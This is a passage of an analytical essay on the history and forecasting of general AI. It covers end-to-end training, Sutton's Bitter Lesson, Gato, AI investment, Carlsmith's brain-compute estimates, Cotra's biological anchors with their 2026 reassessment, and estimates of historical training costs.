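In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) showed that training modules jointly can fail even when each module's task is simple. Each module only had to reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through a bottleneck of four units. One module learned this easily, but each module added to the chain multiplied the training needed by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten attempts had not succeeded after a billion calculations of the error signal. In another test, he added four of these modules to a network that could learn to recognise 99.3 per cent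 of handwritten digits without them, and the combined network learned nothing. Until some modules work reasonably well, none gets a useful training signal, and OpenCog's components were stuck for a similar reason.

Glasmachers expected such problems to prevent end-to-end training from becoming the only method for complex systems. GPT-3 trained successfully with 96 layers, partly because transformers use shortcut connections that help the error signal reach the early layers. The image networks of 2015 used similar connections. Joint training removed much of the work of fitting parts together by hand, but only after people had found designs that could be trained.

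### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the field had been slow to accept how much computing power mattered. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, he wrote, so they build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and as computing gets cheaper, a general method based on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or the structure of minds, and build only methods that can discover such things.

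If Sutton was right, Soar and OpenCog were unlikely to succeed from the start, because their designers decided in advance how a mind divides into parts. The integration problem would still exist, but people would not need to solve it by hand.

Sutton's examples are less representative than they look. They resemble Moravec's, and Hanson had objected in 1998 that progress in such fields naturally follows the speed of computers. GPT-3, which came a year after his essay, is better evidence. Hanson had doubted that faster computers would help machines acquire large amounts of knowledge, and GPT-3 acquired a great deal by processing text that people had written for other purposes.

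Sutton also did not mention large investments in computing power that failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. In his account of speech recognition, computing power became plentiful and researchers then found a way to use it well. The search took decades, and a supporter of the missing-idea explanation could reasonably call it the hard part. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related point in *A Better Lesson* (2019), published six days after Sutton's essay, noting that people had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton had already allowed for this exception, so the two men's disagreement was about how much human design would remain. On language, at least, results over the next few years supported Sutton.

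### One network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presents Gato, a single transformer that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, including conversation, describing pictures, playing Atari video games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted pieces of words, small patches of pictures, button presses and joint movements into sequences of tokens, and Gato used the same parameters for all of them. Whether it produced a word or a movement depended on the preceding tokens.

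Gato got at least half of an expert program's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scored zero. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a system built for that purpose. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

Gato also depended heavily on narrow systems. Most of its training data came from specialist programs, each of which had learned its own task, and Gato learned to imitate them. It could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, and one picture can take more than a hundred, so in some tasks it had access to only the last few moments.

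Training on many kinds of task seems to have made Gato somewhat less skilled at individual ones. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Learning many tasks together helped Gato with some new tasks but not others. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for a network with no earlier training, though Gato's earlier training had included stacking red blocks on blue ones. That training gave no benefit when Gato had to learn a boxing game unlike its other tasks.

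Gato was a weak test of what a large general network could do. Reed and colleagues limited it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time. It trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so by the same rule of thumb, training it took roughly an eightieth as much computation as training GPT-3. DeepMind's follow-up, *RoboCat* (2023), used much the same training procedure on 253 tasks, all of them for robots.

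Later work suggests that learning many tasks together need not weaken a model. *Vero* (2026) compares models trained on one type of visual problem with models trained on a mixture of types, each using 100,000 examples. Training on a single type often left performance on the others unchanged or made it worse. Training on the mixture improved performance on every type, by up to 5.2 points.

### Assemblies that people still design

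Robots also provide some of the best evidence that integration remains a design problem. Many current systems add a new movement module to a model that has already learned from text and pictures. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that training the two together in the obvious way damages the original model. When they told one such robot to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

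The new module starts with random parameters. If *b* in the two-module example is random, the adjustment to *a* is partly random too, and it can spoil what the first module has already learned. Leaving the original model unchanged did not work either, because it had never been trained on robot data. That version failed completely at putting household items in a drawer. The best solution was to block the new module's error signal from reaching the original model, and to train the original model separately to predict the same movements in a simpler form. An earlier design without this protection needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

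*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, calls this the clearest controlled result on such damage. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), training that improves a robot's movements can make it worse at following language. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also describes some robots that use several trained models, one of which may pass written reasoning or a predicted image to another.

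So a defender of the integration explanation has a good reply to Sutton. Goertzel said that the parts of a mind have to fit one another closely, and joint training is the most successful way yet found to make them fit. Perhaps earlier systems lacked this mutual adaptation, and Goertzel was wrong only in thinking that people would have to design it.

This fits the 2015 robot experiment well, since the same parts did much better when trained together, but it fits language models less well. Researchers had trained small networks end to end for decades without producing a general one. GPT-3 differed from those networks mainly in its size, data and transformer design. Joint training was probably necessary, but by 2012 the lack of it was no longer what held the field back.

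### Who paid

Some investors funded AGI research before it had produced much. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the declared aim of building AGI, and raised money from private backers. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for about $650 million. In 2018 DeepMind lost £470 million, which Google's parent company could easily cover. OpenAI began in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion but received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion, which helped pay for the computers that trained GPT-3.

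The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a much larger race. Microsoft put more money into OpenAI within two months, and Google, Meta and Amazon soon expanded their own spending. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, had quarterly operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The whole Strategic Computing programme cost about $2.7 billion in today's money, equal to roughly two weeks of those expenses.

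Anthropic's filing of November 2026 also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than three times what Apollo cost in real terms, and Moravec had hoped in vain for an effort on Apollo's scale. The comparison somewhat overstates the scale of Anthropic's effort. Some payments run until 2045, and about $214 billion of the total depends on contractual conditions or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

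### Was ChatGPT the AGI Sputnik?

Goertzel had predicted that an impressive demonstration of general AI would start a race to fund it. The main results mostly came before the main investments.

| Result | Investment that followed |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | Google bought the Toronto team's company in March 2013, reportedly for $44 million |
| A DeepMind program learned several Atari games, December 2013 | Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about $650 million |
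| GPT-2, February 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Microsoft invested again in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion |

The order does not prove that each result caused the investment after it. Microsoft, for example, also wanted a large customer for its cloud computers. But the early results cost little compared with the sums that followed, so money can hardly explain why they came first. From 2019, investment clearly led to results as well as following them. Microsoft's billion dollars helped OpenAI train GPT-3, ChatGPT grew out of that work, and its popularity attracted far more investment.

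The prediction has therefore held up well, with some differences. The money arrived in steps over ten years, although the largest step followed the most impressive demonstration. Companies led this race, whereas governments had led the one after Sputnik. Little of the money went to hand-integrated systems like OpenCog. Goertzel also might not agree that the demonstration showed general AI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, an interview from before ChatGPT, he described the boom as a "Narrow AI revolution", and in 2023 he still denied that language models alone would lead to human-level AGI. Investors were persuaded by a system general enough to be useful to almost anyone, whether or not it was on the way to AGI.

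### One budget for both

In 2012, budgets for general AI were easy to distinguish from budgets for narrow AI. IBM's Watson answered quiz questions and Google's cars drove, and neither system could do the other's job. The distinction is less clear now because companies sell the same language model to programmers, lawyers and students, and use much of the income to train a more general successor. The computers covered by Anthropic's spending commitments can likewise train new models or run existing ones for customers.

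Estimates of spending on general AI therefore depend heavily on the definition. Most of what OpenAI spends would count under Fitzgerald and colleagues' criterion, a declared aim of AGI, but almost none would under Voss and Jovanović's stricter one. Counting only research and training would be a reasonable compromise, but it would leave out the sales that fund them.

Sponsors used to fund narrow systems rather than general AI because they wanted useful products soon. They still want such products, but since GPT-3 a general model has often been the quickest way to build them, so this demand now helps fund general AI.

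## 2020 to 2026: forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Much of the new money went on computers, which made Moravec's question about how much computing power a mind needs more pressing. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had published Muehlhauser's history of forecasts, released two reports on it. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer must be to do everything a human brain can do. Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when somebody could afford to train a system that could do the same, and her median date was about 2050. By 2026 that looked about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she expected.

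### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He wanted to estimate a computing speed that would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, though a lower speed might also be enough. He compared this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

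Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, relies most on a method that counts the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought it most plausible that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. The number of signals crossing synapses each second is then between

10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 = 10¹⁵.

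In the simplest model, a signal costs 1 FLOP, enough to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated. The whole brain then needs between

10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s and 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. He allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which comes to the same range as before, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and at most doubles the total. Learning changes synapses more slowly than signals cross them, so he thought the computation for learning would probably fit into that range too. He judged the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, to be too slow, too imprecise or too rare to add much.

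His second method, taken from Moravec, was to estimate the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up to the whole. Since 1998 researchers had trained neural networks to predict the retina's output, and these suggested a figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Scaling up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by volume, number of neurons or another measure.

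Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP for each picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. In his middle case, recognising pictures occupies 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and the network would need 100 times as much computation to do it as well as a person. This gives between

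10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

He called these inputs "very made-up", and they are. Still, it would take rather extreme inputs to push the answer far above 10¹⁷.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

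20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so no ordinary computer could exceed 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's energy supply. In theory, a brain could exceed this limit by computing a great deal while erasing very few bits.

The last method compares how much information the brain and computers move around. The research group AI Impacts had used it to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith did not check the calculation.

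He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

### How far off it could be

Accurate models of single neurons are the main reason to suspect that the estimate is too low. In 2020, researchers needed a deep neural network to reproduce one neuron's behaviour accurately. If every neuron takes that much computation, the whole brain takes about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or ten billion FLOP/s per neuron. More evidence has appeared since. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026) reports a study which found that human neurons can perform much more complex computations than other mammals' neurons can, and compares a single neuron in the human cortex to a deep network. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* describes research in which a neuron's hundreds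 of branches let it do several computations at once.

These findings are a good reason to think that 1 FLOP per signal is too little. They don't establish that a machine needs a deep network for every neuron, because imitating a component exactly usually takes far more computation than performing its function. Simulating the electric currents inside a pocket calculator could take billions of operations to add two numbers. Moravec had made the same objection to Sandberg's count of spikes.

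Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and the brain had to evolve to fit in a skull, without being redesigned from scratch. Carlsmith found these arguments stronger than those for a higher figure, but warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and says there is no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸. Those figures match 86 billion neurons each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, at 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing. No brain could sustain that firing rate. At one firing a second, the same calculation gives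 roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, well inside Carlsmith's range.

Much higher numbers are usually estimates of something else. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) repeats a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, but that range is for a faithful copy of a brain, and nobody knows how much biological detail such a copy would need.

### What one chip can and can't do

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI mostly uses. By Carlsmith's best guess, one H100 is as fast as a brain. If the brain's speed is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, matching it would take a hundred H100s, and if it is 10²¹, a million. Even a million is now a realistic number. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI, Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

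Speed is only part of what a computer needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take

10¹⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 12,500 chips.

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ bytes would reduce this to 1,250. Carlsmith mentions that the researcher Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

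The chip also has to fetch data from memory before it can compute with them. If every signal across a synapse requires reading one byte, the brain's traffic is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes a second. An H100 can read a little over 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it would take between 3 and 300 of them to match that rate. A brain avoids much of this traffic because it stores information in the same synapses that process it. When thousands of chips share the work, they also have to exchange signals. Memory and the links between chips have both improved much more slowly than peak computing speed.

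Counting FLOP/s can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Twelve thousand chips is a lot for one artificial person, so "one H100 equals one brain" is wrong as a statement about costs. But several companies could easily afford that many, so none of this supports the claim that computers are still too slow to run a mind.

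### Thirty years of learning

A brain also has to learn what it knows. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and thirty years last about 10⁹ seconds, a person reaches the age of 30 after

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That is a hundred times as much computation as a person has for learning. Grok-3 stored more facts than any person knows, but it could not do the full range of human work, so the brain seems to learn at least a hundred times more efficiently.

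The factor of a hundred is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it performs 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty years and the gap disappears. If it performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the gap is a factor of ten thousand.

The difference in the amount of text is easier to establish. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in about 790 million words in thirty years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly 400 times as many. People also see and touch things, which a word count leaves out, and they can ask about whatever they don't understand. GPT-3 also had to learn dozens of languages and subjects that most people never study. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially since the person ends up with the better grasp of everyday life.

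Perhaps the comparison starts too late, because evolution had been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before the person was born. Cotra estimated how much computation all those nervous systems performed. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ of them alive at any time, and nearly all of them were tiny worms whose nervous systems manage about 10⁵ FLOP/s. The total is

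10¹⁶ × 10²⁰ × 10⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

If even a billionth of this computation counts as training for the human brain, then training the brain took a million times as much computation as training Grok-3 and was not efficient.

However, evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome (leaving aside culture), and the human genome holds about 750 million bytes. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 billion bytes at two bytes each. The genome is therefore too small to record the strengths of 10¹⁴ or more synapses. It can specify how the brain's regions connect, what a baby finds interesting and how synapses change with experience. These are more like a network's design and training method than its trained parameters. So evolution's enormous search mostly produced something that AI researchers would call an idea. This gives the missing-idea explanation some support, although researchers may find a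 different method that works as well.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) announced her attempt to use such numbers to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do that, it would probably have to be about as capable as people. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains how the forecast works.

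Cotra assumed that artificial systems would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so she raised the running speed to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, so she took six guesses based on biology, or "anchors", and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
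| Lifetime | AI learns as efficiently as a growing person | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | AI has to repeat all the computation of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

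The horizon is how long a system must act before it can learn how well it did. It is about a second for a gambler at a slot machine and may be ten years for the founder of a company. Cotra left the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low, as Epoch AI notes in a guide to her framework.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until the size of the economy limited it.

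The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by about 2050 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Two years later, Cotra wrote that this had been close to her overall view at the time.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the future of AI since the 1990s, thought the whole approach was worthless. He explained why in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

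By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's 1988 book had put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second, forecast supercomputers of that speed by about 2010, and expected AGI to follow. The computers came and AGI did not. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

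Only the first is easy to graph. He thought forecasters who extend that graph to a figure from biology were looking for the answer where it was easiest to look, rather than where it was likely to be.

He also compared the method to a forecast based on electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expected AGI when computers first drew 20 watts. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and he saw no reason to expect computation to be different.

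The analogy with power consumption goes too far. Thinking consists of processing information, not using energy, so we can learn more about a mind from a brain's computation than from its power consumption. Yudkowsky was more convincing about the direction of the error. Knowledge accumulates, so the computation that AGI requires can only fall, and an estimate based on today's methods will usually be too high. If AGI was still thirty years away, researchers had time to find methods that nobody could yet describe.

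Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that the computing power required would halve every two to three years, but Yudkowsky doubted that one number could represent all future discoveries. He did not believe what the same rate implied about the past, which was that someone with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power could have matched any AI system of 2021.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way of setting rough limits on the date. This more modest use suits the evidence better, though the early limit did not hold up well. Cotra had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates that, by 2026, many forecasters considered the most likely.

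### The review of 2026

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). He drew on a comparison by John Crox, who had checked the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, against Epoch AI's measurements. The important quantity is effective computation, the computation in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

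| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two expected figures.) On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were quite close.

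Cotra had based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because it seemed a harder and less well-defined target. But later research suggested that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had identified it early on as a weak point.

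A simple sum, much cruder than Cotra's model, gives a sense of how much this matters. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching her middle anchor of 10³³ requires 3.3 billion times as much effective computation. At 3.6 times a year that takes

log(3.3 × 10⁹) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 17 years,

and at 10.7 times a year it takes about nine. The dates are 2037 and 2029. Cotra's median was later than 2037 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to much larger anchors.

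According to Alexander, Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030 for AGI. This account may overstate the effect of the growth rates. In a detailed 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, faster growth alone moved the date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement, unrelated to biology, that the models of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the work of AI research, which cut the estimated requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

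### The critics of the review

Alexander thought the episode reflected fairly well on Cotra, because changing one or two inputs turned a bad forecast into a good one. He also gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting an earlier date, but pointed out that the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted never came.

One critic replied that the way AI improves had changed. By common estimates, GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning at length before answering, which Cotra's model did not measure. Alexander had considered this change and judged it too small to count. He seems right that it was not the kind of break Yudkowsky described, since these models were still large networks trained on text. But a model that leaves out the computation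 used in answering will explain less and less of AI progress.

The same critic had a better argument about the anchors. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but Cotra's ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, and the highest depended on estimates about worms. Alexander defended the averaging on the grounds that the extremes cancel out, and that the forecast hardly changes if only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days is kept. If so, the other anchors added little except an appearance of thoroughness, and the forecast depends on an untested figure. Alexander conceded that the method may just have been lucky.

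Another reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date if she had used a better estimate of algorithmic progress. The reader noted that in 2022, when she moved her forecast up to 2040, she changed several assumptions, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so Cotra had little choice. The reader's suspicion can't be ruled out, but mistaken reliance on one study is enough to explain the error.

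### Hardware, or knowing what to do with it

The measured growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much hardware and algorithms each contribute. Over six years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies computation by about 2,200, and growth of 3 times a year multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by about 730. With both, the largest training runs would reach the middle anchor in 2029. They would not reach it until 2037 if algorithms had stopped improving in 2020, or until 2040 if the training runs had stopped growing instead. Neither hardware nor algorithms therefore accounts for most of the progress, though these calculations treat the two as independent when researchers need computers to find better algorithms.

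In 2020 Cotra predicted that AI would keep improving more or less smoothly as training runs grew. It did, which supports the hardware explanation in that respect.

The older, simpler version of the explanation, that AGI would arrive soon after computers matched the brain's speed, fits the evidence poorly. A supercomputer first reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above Carlsmith's main range. It could have completed the 10²⁴ FLOP of a thirty-year human life in a month. Training GPT-4 took roughly twenty times as many FLOP as such a life, and GPT-4 was still not AGI by most definitions.

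Computers were therefore too weak for the methods people had, but not necessarily too weak for a mind. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, children learn with far less computation than the largest training runs use. Since about 2020, a laboratory that knew a learning method this efficient could have afforded the computers to run it.

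## Whether money could have bought general AI sooner

Moravec complained that AI researchers could never afford a supercomputer. If he was right about what held them back, a rich enough sponsor could have made up for slow computers by buying more of them. Several later attempts to separate the effects of hardware, spending and algorithms suggest that a very large budget could have bought a lot of computation decades earlier, but that the methods of the time would have wasted most of it.

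### One training run at three dates

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates the price of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a current frontier model. Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how statistics could predict the next word of an English text.

ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, ran at about 500 FLOP/s. In nine years without a pause it could have done

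500 × 2.84 × 10⁸ seconds = 1.42 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

It cost $487,000 to build and would have used about $237,000 of electricity, which together come to $12.3 million at 2026 prices. The training run would therefore have cost

$12.3 million × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹¹) ≈ $9 × 10²¹,

or nine billion trillion dollars. That is about 70 million times what the world economy now produces in a year.

By 2012 the fastest computer was Titan, an American supercomputer with a peak speed of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. MIT FutureTech assumes that it would have run at a quarter of this speed in practice, performing 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over its seven-year life. The run would have needed 67 Titans for their full lives, each costing $97 million plus about $30 million for electricity. The total is $8.5 billion, or $12 billion at 2026 prices.

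In 2026 an H100 chip rents for about $1.50 an hour. At 40 per cent of its top speed it does 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that hour, so the run takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $105 million.

### Cheaper computing or bigger budgets

MIT FutureTech reports that the price of computation fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, but the figures it used imply a fall of 719 billion-fold. The price fell another 114-fold from 2012 to 2026, a smaller drop mainly because the period is much shorter. Computation per dollar grew an average of 1.51-fold a year before 2012 and 1.40-fold a year afterwards.

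The mistake affects the main argument. MIT FutureTech calculates that before 2012 hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment, and concludes from this that efficiency was the binding constraint on AI. With the correct figure, efficiency grew only about 1.7 times as much as investment.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that its growth rates for investment do not measure dollars. The rates, 1.5 times a year up to 2012 and 4.3 times a year since, almost exactly match those of training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that training compute doubled every 20 months before deep learning, or grew 1.5 times a year, and Epoch AI puts its growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year. Training compute grows both when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more compute, so to find the growth in spending, we have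 to divide the growth in compute by the growth in compute per dollar.

| | 1946 to 2012 | 2012 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute, at MIT FutureTech's rates | 420 billion times | 740 million times |
| Growth in computation per dollar | 719 billion times | 114 times |
| Implied growth in spending on a training run | 0.6 times | 6.5 million times |

A 6.5-million-fold increase over 14 years is equivalent to 3.1-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found the same rate in its cost estimates for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. The cost of training the largest models now grows 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

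The corrected figures support MIT FutureTech's conclusion about hardware better than the original ones did. Until 2012, cheaper computing accounted for essentially all the growth in training compute, and spending on a typical run hardly changed. The 0.6 figure is very rough, both because a small error in a yearly rate becomes a large one over 66 years and because there were no machine-learning systems to measure in 1946.

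But the funding explanation also predicts flat spending. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have cost $56 at Titan's prices. If developers could increase spending by a factor of millions after 2012, somebody could presumably have increased it earlier. MIT FutureTech rules this out for 1946, when no budget on Earth would have been enough, but that doesn't rule it out for 1995 or 2005.

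### Sixteen million graphics cards

Epoch AI simulated how large a training run AlexNet's creators could have done with more of the same graphics cards. The simulation included the delays that arise when cards sharing the work exchange results. Because of these delays, buying more cards helps only up to a point, after which the cards spend too much time waiting for one another.

The largest efficient run would have used 10²⁶ FLOP over three months on about 16 million cards. The cards would have formed 1,024 groups, each working on different examples. Each group would have split the network's layers into 32 stages, with 512 cards sharing the work of each stage. At $300 each, the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion.

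Epoch AI puts the price of the chips used to train GPT-4 at about $400 million, a twelfth as much. The price MIT FutureTech estimates fell by a factor of 114 over a similar period, but the two ratios measure different things. Epoch AI counts the full price of chips that would last for years, and leaves out electricity and buildings. MIT FutureTech counts the cost of a machine only for the part of its life that the training run uses up.

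The runs also differ in size. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the simulated run, so its chips were only about two and a half times cheaper for each operation. That is a small gain for ten years, but AlexNet's cards were mass-market products for video games, and Nvidia charges far more for data-centre chips. Titan was expensive because scientists had paid for a machine that could calculate with very precise numbers, and MIT FutureTech uses its speed at that precision. Titan was nearly three times as fast at the lower precision that neural networks need, and using that speed would reduce the $12 billion to a little over $4 billion.

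The graphics cards also look cheaper if their owner keeps using them, because over two years they could do eight runs, which brings their cost to $600 million per run. Sixteen million cards drawing 244 watts each need 3.9 gigawatts, so electricity at six cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $500 million to each run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2012 might therefore have cost from just over $1 billion to $12 billion. Google could have afforded that, though the run would have needed about four times as much power as one of today's largest AI data centres.

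### What an Apollo budget could have bought

Moravec's prices allow a similar estimate for earlier years and a smaller target, the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Suppose a sponsor buys basic $1,000 personal computers and runs them continuously for three years, and each instruction does the work of one FLOP.

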